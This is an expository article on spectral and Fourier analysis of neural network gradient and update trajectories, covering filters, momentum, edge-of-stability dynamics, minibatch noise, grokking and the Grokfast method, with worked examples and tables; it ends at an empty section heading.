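# Spectral Analysis of Gradient Trajectories for Monitoring Neural Network Training

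## Training as a time series

Spectral analysis of gradient trajectories is a family of methods for studying how a neural network learns. Training changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, many thousands of times. Researchers record these changes in order, treat the record as a signal, and use methods from signal processing to split it into slow and fast components or into a few dominant patterns. Some hope to use the results to monitor training. If the signal changed before a model acquired a new ability, the people running the training could learn of the ability before ordinary test scores showed it. Most of the evidence so far comes from small models.

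### From gradients to a series

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the training examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the slope of the loss as that parameter changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small distance against its slope. Computing the gradient over a large dataset at every step takes too much computation, so each step usually uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, and *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) defines the noise in this procedure as the difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient.

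The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into movement. The simplest one multiplies the gradient by a constant, the learning rate. Many optimizers add momentum, a running blend of past gradients, which Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Performance Analysis of Momentum Method*, analyse in this form:

m(t) = a·m(t−1) + b·g(t), θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·m(t)

Here θ is a parameter, g its gradient, m the momentum and η the learning rate. One common choice is a = 0.9 with b = 1; another sets b = 1 − a. The optimizer Adam also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. AdamW, the version used in most of the experiments below, adds weight decay, which shrinks the parameters toward zero at each step.

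Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, cover all of these cases with one definition. The update at step t is

u(t) = θ(t+1) − θ(t)

The updates to a single parameter, u(0), u(1), u(2), ..., form an ordinary time series. A model with a million parameters produces a million such series of equal length, and its gradients produce a million more. Lee and colleagues use updates and gradients interchangeably because, they argue, the two are linearly related. This is correct for plain momentum with constant settings, although momentum still changes the series considerably. Adam's division breaks the linearity. It therefore matters whether a study records updates or gradients.

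### Frequencies, power and filters

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a series of N numbers as a sum of waves. For each whole number k from 0 to N − 1 it computes

U(k) = Σ u(t)·e^(−2πikt/N), summing over t = 0, …, N − 1

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine that each complete k cycles over the record, so the magnitude of U(k) measures how strongly the series oscillates at k/N cycles per step. When the series is real-valued, the coefficients above N/2 mirror those below it. The highest frequency is therefore half a cycle per step, which is a wave that goes up on one step and down on the next.

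The power spectrum, P(k) = |U(k)|²/N, shows how much of the series' squared size lies at each frequency. Parseval's theorem guarantees that nothing goes missing in the translation. DSPRelated's *Rayleigh Energy Theorem (Parseval's Theorem)* gives the exact statement:

Σ |u(t)|² = (1/N) Σ |U(k)|²

A series has the same total power whether we sum over time or over frequency, so we can measure the share of that power that comes from slow or fast changes. For a whole model, we can transform each parameter's series separately and add up the powers at each frequency.

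Eight successive updates of one parameter might be 4, −2, 4, −2, 4, −2, 4, −2, in some small unit. They consist of a steady drift of 1 plus a component that alternates between +3 and −3. The transform gives U(0) = 8 and U(4) = 24, with zero everywhere else. The power is therefore 8 at frequency zero and 72 at half a cycle per step. The total is 80, which equals the sum of the squared updates.

The flip accounts for nine tenths of the power, but each flip undoes the one before, so the parameter's movement of 8 over the eight steps comes entirely from the drift. A component can therefore dominate the spectrum and contribute nothing to where the model ends up. This arithmetic does not settle whether Lee and colleagues are right that slow gradients drive generalization.

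A low-pass filter keeps slow components and weakens fast ones. The most familiar is the moving average, which replaces each value by the mean of the last M values. It multiplies the size of a component at frequency f by sin(πfM) / (M·sin(πf)), ignoring the sign. Momentum is a low-pass filter too. From the formula of Li and colleagues, momentum with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 leaves a constant gradient unchanged and cuts a component that flips every step to about one nineteenth. Applied to the example, the filters leave the following:

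| Filter | Drift | Size of flip | Flip's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 90% |
| Average of 2 steps | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Average of 3 steps | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Average of 5 steps | 1 | 0.6 | 26% |
| Momentum, a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 1 | 0.16 | 2% |

Averaging two steps removes more of the fast component than averaging five, because an even window always holds as many ups as downs. This uneven filtering is one reason the moving average is "a very poor low-pass filter", in the words of *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing*, which also rates it as good as any filter at reducing random noise. The last row shows why the choice between gradients and updates matters. If the eight numbers were gradients, and the pattern went on long enough for momentum to settle, a series with 90% of its power in the fast component would produce updates with 2% there. Two studies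 of the same run, one measuring gradients and the other updates, could then correctly report different levels of noise.

Real training is less regular than this. Learning rates change on a schedule and gradients shrink or grow, so one spectrum for a whole run mixes stages that have little in common. Li and colleagues handle changing momentum settings by dividing training into 300 stages and holding the settings constant within each. Shorter stretches give coarser frequency resolution, because two frequencies can be separated in a record of N steps only if they differ by at least about 1/N. Within 1,000 steps, an oscillation with a 10,000-step period looks much like a drift.

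### Three meanings of "spectral"

The words "spectral" and "Fourier" have three meanings in this literature, and work on the same small network can use all three. The meaning used above is frequencies over training time.

"Spectral" can also refer to singular values. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, stacks consecutive updates of the whole model as the rows of a matrix, using a rolling window that moves forward through training, and computes the matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly the model moved in each independent direction. They don't measure how quickly the updates fluctuate, because reordering the rows changes the frequencies but not the singular values. For example, if a model has two parameters, one changing by 1 at every step and the other alternately by +3 and −3, eight updates give singular values of √8 ≈ 2.8 for the first direction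 and √72 ≈ 8.5 for the second. The second direction has the larger singular value even though it produces no net movement. Xu looks for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values, the spectral edge ratio, and places the border between signal and noise there. *From SGD to Spectra* also concerns singular values, but those of the weight matrices rather than of their changes.

Eigenvalues can represent frequencies when they come from a rule that describes how a series changes over time. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) fits a linear rule that predicts each state of a series from the one before. The size of each eigenvalue gives a rate of growth or decay, and its angle in the complex plane gives a frequency. In the two-parameter example, the eigenvalues are 1 for the drift and −1 for the flip. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and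 Kanamori, 2026) applies DMD to the probabilities that a model assigns to correct answers, not to its gradients.

The remaining kind of frequency counts cycles across input values, not over training time. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so modulo 113, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small network that had learned to add modulo 113. The network represents each input a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, mainly for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Here k is the frequency, measured in cycles across the numbers 0 to 112. The network then uses trigonometric identities to combine these waves so that they reinforce one another at the correct sum and largely cancel elsewhere. These frequencies remain in the network after training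 ends, when its updates are zero and so is any spectrum of them over training time.

A spectrum depends on the choice of waves. Earlier work on modular multiplication found solutions that seemed to need all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that dense spectrum to the use of a transform suited to addition. It finds that the network's representation of its inputs is sparse under the transform suited to multiplication.

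### What checkpoints leave out

Recording every update takes a lot of storage. The 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 takes up about half a gigabyte at four bytes per parameter, so saving it at each of 10,000 steps would fill about five terabytes. Researchers often work instead from checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at wider intervals. In one experiment, Xu trained a model on simple children's stories for 10,000 steps and saved it every 200 steps, which gives 51 checkpoints and 50 differences between consecutive checkpoints for each run.

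Detecting a wave requires at least two samples per cycle, so checkpoints 200 steps apart cannot resolve periods shorter than 400 steps. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next gives the sum of the 200 updates between them, which is 200 times their average, so the subtraction acts as a low-pass filter. If the drift-plus-flip series continued for thousands of steps, every difference would equal exactly 200. The differences would preserve the drift but remove the flip, which accounts for 90% of the original power.

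However, the filter does not completely remove oscillations that are too fast for the record to show. By the moving-average formula, a component with a period of 300 steps keeps about 41% of its amplitude in the average over 200 steps. It then appears in the record as a component with a period of 600 steps, an effect called aliasing. Saving the single-step update at every 200th step would be worse. In the example, it would yield 4, 4, 4 and so on, an apparent drift four times the true one.

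Claims about fast components need records at or near every step. Checkpoint studies such as Xu's describe movement over hundreds of steps, so an "update" in those studies spans many more steps than it does in the work of Lee and colleagues.

### Grokking and the demands on an alarm

Most attempts to use such signals as warnings have started with grokking, in which a model generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely rose above chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

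The addition network of Nanda and colleagues shows the usual course of training on a shorter scale. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them, with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001. Each step used the full training set, so the run had no minibatch noise. The network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 steps, but the loss on unseen sums stayed high and flat until step 9,400. It then fell abruptly, and the transition was over by about step 14,000.

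The network was changing during the flat stretch. Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in its outputs that the finished network uses, and measured the loss again. This "restricted loss" began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did. The finding makes monitoring appealing because it shows a gradual change beneath an abrupt one. But the restricted loss would have been useless as an alarm, because the five frequencies can only be identified from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not predict when the transition would come.

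The delay varies too much for a rule of thumb. In Lee and colleagues' baseline run on modular multiplication, the network fitted its training data at around step 500 and reached 95% accuracy on unseen problems at step 39,890. On a related task, Power and colleagues found that when the training share was near 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. The setup remains standard, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces it with addition modulo 97 and half of the pairs for training.

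An alarm has to come early to be useful. Its lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the event, so it depends on how the event is defined. Wang and colleagues date grokking from the step at which test accuracy passes 99%. By that strict standard, an alarm raised when test accuracy first rose above chance in Power's division run would have had a lead time of several hundred thousand steps. A long lead time therefore means little unless we know how much warning the plain curves would have given.

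The alarm must also stay silent when no event is coming, which is tested on negative runs, in which the event never happens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, defines the false-alarm rate as the share of these runs in which the alarm sounds. But a run can look negative only because it ended too early. If Lee and colleagues had stopped their baseline at step 30,000, it would have passed for a run that never groks, and an alarm in it would have counted as false. Howe therefore separates runs that ran out of time from runs in which the ability cannot form. A more sensitive threshold gives more lead time but also causes more false alarms.

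Another comparison is with the loss, which takes no extra computation to monitor. Wang and colleagues point out that in grokking, loss and accuracy stay nearly flat during the wait for generalization and do not directly show when it will end. In other settings, the loss can be a competitive predictor. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points, and tried to forecast when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying. One rule used a precursor, an internal structure known to form before this ability, and another used the training loss. Both ranked the runs by the timing of the event equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but the precursor gave a median of 975 steps of warning and the loss gave 50. Howe's precursor was a pattern of attention between neighbouring words, not a spectrum in any of the three senses.

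## Theory: why updates contain fast and slow components

To judge a spectral alarm, we need to know what spectrum training produces when no new ability is forming. We can work out much of this from a model with a single parameter.

### One parameter in a valley

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss usually looks like a parabola, L(x) = ½λx², where x is the parameter's distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The slope at x is λx, so gradient descent with learning rate η gives

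x(t+1) = x(t) − ηλ·x(t) = (1 − ηλ)·x(t)

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.99 and the distance decays slowly, taking 69 steps to halve. If ηλ = 1, a single step reaches the minimum. If ηλ = 1.9, the multiplier is −0.9, so each step moves the parameter to the other side of the valley and reduces its distance by a tenth. At ηλ = 2, the parameter jumps between the same two points with a period of two steps, and above 2 the jumps grow. Plain gradient descent on a parabola therefore diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η.

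Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the loss behaves like a separate parabola with its own curvature λ. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the component along a direction of curvature 1 decays slowly, while the component along a direction of curvature 190 flips sign at every step. One run can therefore contain fast and slow components even without noise.

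### Minibatch noise and its spectrum

Minibatches add a random error to each gradient. The simplest assumption is white noise, in which the errors ε(t) are independent, average to zero and have variance σ². Writing r for 1 − ηλ, the rule becomes

x(t+1) = r·x(t) − η·ε(t)

For a wave of frequency f, moving one step ahead multiplies the value by e^(2πif). The rule therefore ties the size of each wave in x to the size of the same wave in the noise, and the power spectrum of the positions is

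Pₓ(f) = η²σ² / (1 − 2r·cos 2πf + r²)

An update is the difference between two successive positions. Taking that difference multiplies the power at frequency f by 2 − 2·cos 2πf, so the updates have the spectrum

P(f) = η²σ²·(2 − 2·cos 2πf) / (1 − 2r·cos 2πf + r²)

Domingo-Enrich (2022) does this calculation for any number of parameters in *Computing the Variance of Shuffling Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*. Summing the position spectrum over all frequencies gives a variance of ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)) in each direction. In a regression problem with five parameters and 1,000 examples, the formula predicted a mean squared distance from the minimum of 1.2787 × 10⁻⁵, and ten runs of six million steps gave 1.2786 × 10⁻⁵.

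The table shows what the model predicts for a process that has settled around its minimum. Variances and powers are in units of η²σ².

| ηλ | Variance of positions | Correlation of successive positions | Variance of updates | Update power at f = 0 | Update power at f = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 0.99 | 1.005 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 20 | 0 | 400 |

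At frequency zero, the Fourier transform is the sum of the updates, which is the net distance travelled, so the power there is that distance squared, divided by the number of steps N. A settled parameter stays near its minimum, so its power at zero shrinks like 1/N as the record grows. A parameter that drifts by v per step travels vN, so its power at zero grows as v²N. Where the loss is flat, noise produces a pure random walk, whose squared distance grows in proportion to N, so its power at zero stays constant. Lasting power near zero frequency is thus a sign of drift, and computing it for several record lengths helps distinguish drift from a random walk.

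For small ηλ, the update spectrum looks like white noise except for a dip around zero frequency, so the test needs a record long enough to resolve the dip. The dip reaches half depth at a frequency of about ηλ/2π, which corresponds to a period of about 630 steps when ηλ = 0.01 and about 63,000 steps when ηλ = 0.0001. In a shorter record, a settled direction would look like a random walk.

### Critical slowing down

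The same formulas explain the best-known family of warning signals for abrupt change, which ecologists and climate scientists developed. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) describes the mechanism behind most of them, called critical slowing down. As a system approaches the point where its current state becomes unstable, it recovers from disturbances more slowly, and its fluctuations grow and become more alike from one moment to the next.

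In the one-parameter model, it happens when the curvature vanishes. If ηλ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, the time to halve a disturbance rises from about 7 steps to 69 and then 693. The correlation between successive positions rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999, and the variance of the positions grows roughly tenfold each time.

These changes are barely visible in the updates. Over the same range, the variance of the updates falls from 1.05 to 1.005 to 1.0005, in the units of the table, and the correlation between successive updates, −ηλ/2, goes from −0.05 to almost zero. The only visible change in their spectrum is that the dip at zero frequency narrows. A monitor for critical slowing down should therefore analyse positions, or some quantity computed from them, rather than updates.

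Even in positions, the variance can fail as a signal, because its formula assumes that the noise stays the same while the curvature falls. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, assume instead that gradient noise is proportional to curvature. The λ in the variance formula then cancels, and the variance hardly changes as the valley flattens, although the correlation still rises. They tested one consequence by continuing to train ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The parameters wandered about equally far in two directions whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six. This compares directions at one stage of training, so it doesn't prove that the cancellation holds over time, but it makes variance a less trustworthy signal than correlation.

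A physical experiment in Pavithran and Sujith (2021), *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, supports the same conclusion. They heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long air duct, where the quiet air breaks into loud, self-sustaining oscillation above a certain heater power. The correlation between successive pressure readings rose well before the onset, but the variance began to rise only at about the onset. The warning time shrank as they raised the voltage faster, following an inverse power law, so a fast enough change left too little time to act.

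Some transitions give no such warning. Noise can throw a system from one stable state into another without any earlier loss of stability, and a parameter that changes too quickly can move the system too far from its old state to return. Pavithran and Sujith cite Wilkat and colleagues, who found no critical slowing down before human epileptic seizures and conjectured that loss of stability, noise and fast parameter change may act together in these seizures. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) points out that the method also needs fast, independent fluctuations to reveal how stable the system is. Nanda and colleagues' addition network had no minibatch noise, so it lacked these fluctuations. Even when the signals do emerge, they may do so only very close to the transition.

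A more basic doubt is whether grokking involves a loss of stability at all. Critical slowing down would precede grokking only if it does, and a sudden jump in test accuracy is not enough to show this. A network's parameters can drift steadily down a smooth slope while its answers on unseen problems switch from wrong to right. Test accuracy then jumps without any valley flattening or any state losing stability.

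### The edge of stability

As ηλ approaches 2, the upper limit of stability, recovery slows and the variance grows again, but successive positions become negatively correlated and the power concentrates at half a cycle per step. Networks often reach this limit, and their behavior there differs from what the quadratic model predicts.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, train a Vision Transformer, another kind of image classifier, on a subset of CIFAR-10, using full-batch updates and a learning rate η of 0.01. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rose until it reached 2/η = 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the training loss went up. On a parabola the oscillation would have grown without limit, but here the sharpness dropped below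 200 and the oscillation shrank. Similar episodes followed. For the rest of training the sharpness stayed near 200 while the loss fell in the long run, a regime called the edge of stability. Theory does not yet explain why sharpness tends to rise.

The explanation for the recovery lies in how the curvature itself varies. Let w be the centre of the oscillation, e the sharpest direction, s the current displacement along it and S the sharpness. To second order in s, the gradient at the displaced point is

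∇L(w + s·e) ≈ ∇L(w) + s·S·e + ½s²·∇S(w)

The middle term changes sign with s and drives the parameters back and forth. The last term contains s², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent therefore always pushes the centre toward lower sharpness, and pushes harder as the oscillation grows.

An oscillation can settle at a finite size. For example, *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) analyses the loss ½Sx² − ¼Qx⁴, whose curvature decreases away from x = 0, and finds a stable oscillation with x² = (S − 2/η)/Q. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, S = 21 and Q = 1, the slope at x = 1 is 21 − 1 = 20, so the step is 2 and the parameter lands on −1. The next step takes it back to 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

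Cohen and colleagues then average over the oscillation. The middle term vanishes, because s averages to zero, and the smoothed path obeys what they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η·[∇L(w) + ½V·∇S(w)]

Here V is the average of s². They find its value by requiring the sharpness to stay exactly at 2/η. With one sharp direction, this gives V = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|². The derivation is informal, but the resulting path stays close to that of real training. The central flow acts like a low-pass filter, except that it also includes the lasting effect of the oscillation on the slow path.

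It also splits the training loss into two parts. To leading order, the average measured loss is the loss at the centre plus ½S·V, and this second term equals V/η at the edge. The loss at the centre falls steadily, and Cohen and colleagues regard it as a hidden measure of progress. The second term can rise by itself, so a jump in the training loss need not mean that the model has lost anything it had learned.

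The models of 2026 follow the size of the oscillation as it changes. Rod Flow tracks the midpoint of two successive positions and half the difference between them. The midpoint is the two-step moving average, which removes a pure sign flip completely. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, writes each position as w + (−1)ᵗ·s·e and gives separate equations for the centre, the direction and the size. The size obeys

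s(t+1) = s(t)·(ηS − 1)

so at ηS = 2.02 the oscillation grows by 2% per step. Because it needs time to grow, its size lags behind the sharpness. The sharpness overshoots 2/η and then swings around it with shrinking amplitude, which the central flow cannot reproduce because it holds the sharpness at the limit. The delay also produces a spike in the loss at the onset. When Marion simulated the centre's path with finer steps, the spikes became smaller while the sharpness still stabilized, which suggests that they come from the coarse steps of gradient descent.

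In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), Regis and Chewi relate these models through three time scales, which they take from work by Berthier. The oscillation changes sign at every step, its size adjusts over an intermediate time, and the centre drifts slowly. Rod flow averages over the sign changes alone, while central flow also averages over the intermediate scale. For small swings, their equations imply an intermediate period of about 2π/√(2q) steps, where q is the amount by which ηS would rise per step if there were no oscillation. With q = 0.0005, the period is about 200 steps. Since the push on the centre depends on s², the slow part of the updates also varies with this period, and a low-pass filter would not remove that variation. A monitor would show a low-frequency oscillation caused by the interaction of learning rate and curvature.

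The intermediate scale also affects singular values. Regis and Chewi studied a small network with two directions at the edge. At any moment the network oscillated along one axis, but that axis rotated within a plane. Their measure of the effective number of directions, which equals 1 for a single direction and 2 for two equally strong ones, was 1 for a single step and 1.67 for an average over 250 steps. Counting dominant directions in a rolling window can therefore give different results for the same motion, depending on the length of the window.

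Cohen et al. and Marion tested their models in full-batch training. Regis and Chewi extend both kinds of flow to momentum, Adam and AdamW. Researchers have observed similar behaviour in minibatch training, but Cohen et al. leave deriving a central flow for that case as an open problem.

### Momentum as a filter

Li and colleagues derive momentum's filtering effect at every frequency from its update rule, m(t) = u·m(t−1) + v·g(t), where u and v are the coefficients written a and b earlier. Suppose that the gradient is a pure wave, g(t) = e^(iωt), where ω = 2πf. Once the start-up effects have died away, the momentum is the same wave multiplied by some constant H. Substituting it into the rule gives

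H = u·H·e^(−iω) + v, and therefore H = v / (1 − u·e^(−iω))

The squared size of the denominator is (1 − u·cos ω)² + (u·sin ω)² = 1 − 2u·cos ω + u², so momentum multiplies the amplitude of each wave by

|H(ω)| = |v| / √(1 − 2u·cos ω + u²)

With the common choice u = 0.9 and v = 1, the gain is 1/0.1 = 10 at zero frequency and 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53 at half a cycle per step. Momentum amplifies waves with periods longer than about 5.7 steps and weakens shorter ones. Setting v = 0.1 divides every gain by ten but doesn't change the shape of the curve. Li and colleagues use the formula to design an optimizer whose filter changes during training.

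In training, the gradient depends on where momentum has already moved the parameters. This feedback creates oscillations that the formula leaves out because it treats the gradient as a given signal. On the parabola with u = 0.9 and v = 1, any ηλ between about 0.0026 and 3.8 makes the parameter swing around the minimum like a damped pendulum. The period is about 71 steps for ηλ = 0.01 and 20 steps for ηλ = 0.1. Each swing dies away within a few dozen steps, but minibatch noise keeps starting new ones, so the update spectrum has broad bumps at periods set by the curvature.

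Momentum also raises the edge of stability. A lasting sign flip requires ηvλ = 2(1 + u), so the limit on the sharpness is 3.8/η with v = 1 and 38/η with v = 0.1. Regis and Chewi's formula for Adam has the same factor of 38 at the usual momentum setting, but it applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each parameter. A monitor that compared the sharpness with 2/η in such a run would predict the oscillation far too early.

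### Motion after training has settled

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, argue that real settled networks follow closed loops, whereas the white-noise model predicts that they only jitter around a minimum. In the networks they measured, gradient noise was almost entirely confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions. They reason that, under some further assumptions, noise this uneven adds a steady circulating force to the random motion.

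To look for the loops, they trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They saved the weights after each epoch, discarded the first 1,000 epochs and took the Fourier transform of the changes from one epoch to the next. They reasoned that random motion would give a flat spectrum, but they found extra power at low frequencies. The weights also remained correlated with their values from much earlier in the run.

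The excess is, if anything, more striking under the quadratic model, which predicts almost no power there once the process has settled. But loops are only one possible cause. The gradient over the full dataset was still shrinking, by about a factor of three over the run, so slow drift could have contributed. A nearly flat direction also produces long correlations without any circulation. And the spectrum had no sharp peaks, which Chaudhari and Soatto attribute to nonlinear effects that spread out each oscillation. Their data support non-random slow motion more strongly than they support closed loops.

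Kunin and colleagues agree that the parameters oscillate during training but dispute that they trace closed loops. In their theory, the parameters oscillate along each eigenvector of the Hessian at its own rate, and the combined path closes only if the ratios between these rates are rational. A real network has so many unrelated rates that the path should move over a whole surface without repeating. In their ResNet-18 run, plots of position against velocity along single eigenvectors showed noisy rotations, and the dominant frequency varied between eigenvectors.

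They also found that a network's weights keep moving after its performance has stopped improving. When they trained five standard image classifiers for ten more epochs, the size of each step stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps, Nᶜ. The power at zero frequency is that squared distance divided by N, so it changes as Nᶜ⁻¹. If c is above 1, low-frequency power grows with the length of the record, as it would with drift, even though the network's performance is no longer changing. Drift is therefore weak evidence of learning unless something else confirms it.

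### The order of the data

Drawing each example at random with replacement would produce white noise. Most training code instead goes through the whole dataset once per epoch, and Domingo-Enrich shows that this changes the noise's spectrum. Let n be the number of steps in an epoch. If the code shuffles the data once and reuses the order, the noise repeats every n steps, and all of its power lies in sharp lines at frequencies 1/n, 2/n, 3/n and so on. With 100 steps per epoch, the lines have periods of 100, 50, about 33 and fewer steps.

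Reshuffling before every epoch removes the lines but leaves the noise with little power at frequencies well below 1/n, because each example appears exactly once per epoch and the errors cancel over that epoch. A slowly responding parameter mostly follows low-frequency noise, so it stays much closer to its minimum than with random draws. In the regression problem described earlier, the mean squared distance from the minimum was about 31 times smaller with reshuffling than with random draws, and 60 times smaller with one fixed order. With momentum of 0.8, the reductions were about 7-fold and 12-fold.

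These results assume that each example's error does not depend on the current parameters. When Domingo-Enrich made the noise much stronger in some directions than in others, the approximation became less accurate, especially for the shuffled methods. Chaudhari and Soatto found this kind of uneven noise in networks. The lines at multiples of 1/n should still appear in some form, because a fixed order repeats regardless of the noise.

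### What a monitor could misread

Each training setting affects the spectrum differently, and several of these effects resemble the signals that a monitor would look for. Each example below uses the formulas above and changes only the setting named.

| Change | Quantity a monitor might track | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate cut tenfold, so that ηλ falls from 0.01 to 0.001 | Update power at a period of 1,000 steps, relative to the highest frequency | 0.28 | 0.98 |
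| Momentum raised from 0.9 to 0.95 | Power gain at zero frequency divided by power gain at the highest | 361 | 1,521 |
| Batch size quadrupled | Share of update power due to a steady drift | 10% | 31% |
| Fixed data order replaced by reshuffling | Share of noise power in sharp lines at multiples of 1/n | 100% | 0% |

The first three changes all make the slow part of the updates look stronger. Someone who believes, as Lee and colleagues do, that slow gradients drive generalization could mistake any of these changes for a sign that grokking is about to happen. Learning-rate cuts are the most likely source of confusion because most training schedules include them.

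Kunin and colleagues confirmed such effects in a real network. They resumed training the same ResNet-18 many times, varying the learning rate η, the batch size B or the momentum u while holding the other two fixed. In their theory, the mean squared update is proportional to η²/(B(1 − u²)). After they calibrated the theory on one run, it predicted the others accurately, which they took as strong evidence that the network had stayed in the same valley throughout. Changing any of the three settings could also push the exponent c above or below 1. A larger learning rate lowered c, so the network took bigger steps but its distance from the start grew more slowly.

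Comparing a run with earlier runs on the same schedule can remove much of this confusion, because the operator chooses the settings and knows when they change. The comparison helps less with the edge of stability, because the step at which oscillation begins depends on how fast the sharpness rises, and that varies with the network and its data as well as the learning rate.

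## Intervention experiments: amplifying or removing frequencies

Slow movement in the updates can have several causes, so observation alone cannot show how it affects learning. An experiment can test this by amplifying or removing some frequencies during training and checking whether learning changes. Lee and colleagues did this with a method called Grokfast, which most later work on speeding up grokking uses as a baseline.

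### The Grokfast filter

Lee and colleagues noted that in a grokking run, the training loss falls within hundreds of steps, while the loss on unseen problems takes tens of thousands to fall. They inferred that the fast-varying part of the updates causes overfitting and the slow-varying part causes generalization. If so, amplifying the slow part should make the model generalize sooner.

Grokfast changes the gradient before the optimizer receives it:

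ĝ(t) = g(t) + λ·(average of recent gradients)

Here λ is an amplification factor, not the curvature it stood for in the previous section. The optimizer treats ĝ as if it were the ordinary gradient. One version, Grokfast-MA, takes the plain mean of the last w gradients and so has to store w copies of the gradient. The other, Grokfast-EMA, stores a single running average μ and updates it at each step:

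μ(t) = α·μ(t−1) + (1 − α)·g(t), ĝ(t) = g(t) + λ·μ(t)

The running average has the same form as momentum, so its effect on a wave of frequency f follows from the same algebra. Including the raw gradient, the filter multiplies the wave's amplitude by

|1 + λ(1 − α) / (1 − α·e^(−2πif))|

The published code defaults to α = 0.98 and λ = 2. With these values, the fraction equals 2 at zero frequency, for a total gain of 3. At half a cycle per step, it equals 0.04/1.98 ≈ 0.02, for a total gain of 1.02. The running average by itself passes half the power at a period of about 311 steps.

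| Period of the wave (steps) | Total gain in amplitude |
|---|---|
| Infinite (steady drift) | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.88 |
| 311 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.02 |

Grokfast therefore triples the drift and leaves the fast components almost unchanged, without removing any frequency. Ordinary momentum of 0.9 already amplifies drift 19 times as much as components that flip sign every step, but it amplifies components with periods of 200 and 20,000 steps almost equally. Grokfast amplifies the 200-step component by 1.8 and the 20,000-step component by 3.

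### Results on modular multiplication

In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 with the Adam optimizer. They searched a grid of settings for Grokfast-MA and chose w = 100 and λ = 5. Larger values of either did not always help. Because the network fits its training data at around step 500, they also tried changing the gradient only from that point on.

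| Gradient up to step 500 | Gradient after step 500 | Steps to 95% validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| g | g | 39,890 |
| g + 5·average | g + 5·average | 2,940 |
| g | g + 5·average | 1,920 |
| g | 5·average | Did not converge |

Adding weight decay of 0.01 to the run that used the filter throughout cut the time from 2,940 steps to 790, which is 50 times faster than the baseline. In wall-clock time it was only about 20.5 times faster, because handling 100 stored gradients raised the time per step from 0.15 to 0.37 seconds. Grokfast-EMA, with weight decay of 0.005, needed 910 steps. It added almost nothing to the time per step, so it was about 44 times faster in both steps and wall-clock time.

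### Images, molecules and film reviews

Lee and colleagues also tried Grokfast-EMA on three tasks outside arithmetic. The networks grokked only with small training sets and unusually large starting weights.

Grokfast trained a network on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its filter reduced the steps to the target accuracy from 44,022 to 2,001, a factor of 22, and raised the final accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%. The paper gives the target as 95% validation accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with those final figures. The settings were α = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, so the filter amplified drift by only 10%. Raising the learning rate by a tenth would have about the same effect on the slow components, and it is hard to see how that could produce a 22-fold speed-up. The filtered run also used a weight decay of 2.0, compared with AdamW's usual default of 0.01. If the baseline used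 the default, weight decay is the more likely cause of the speed-up.

On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, the network predicted how easily an electric field distorts each molecule. The lowest validation loss fell from 0.00659 to 0.00348, but the experiment used only 100 molecules, half of them for validation. On IMDb film reviews, the best accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews rose from 84% to 90%, a difference of about 15 reviews in a validation set of 250. These results are encouraging but give little reason to expect a similar benefit in ordinary training.

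### The choice of baseline

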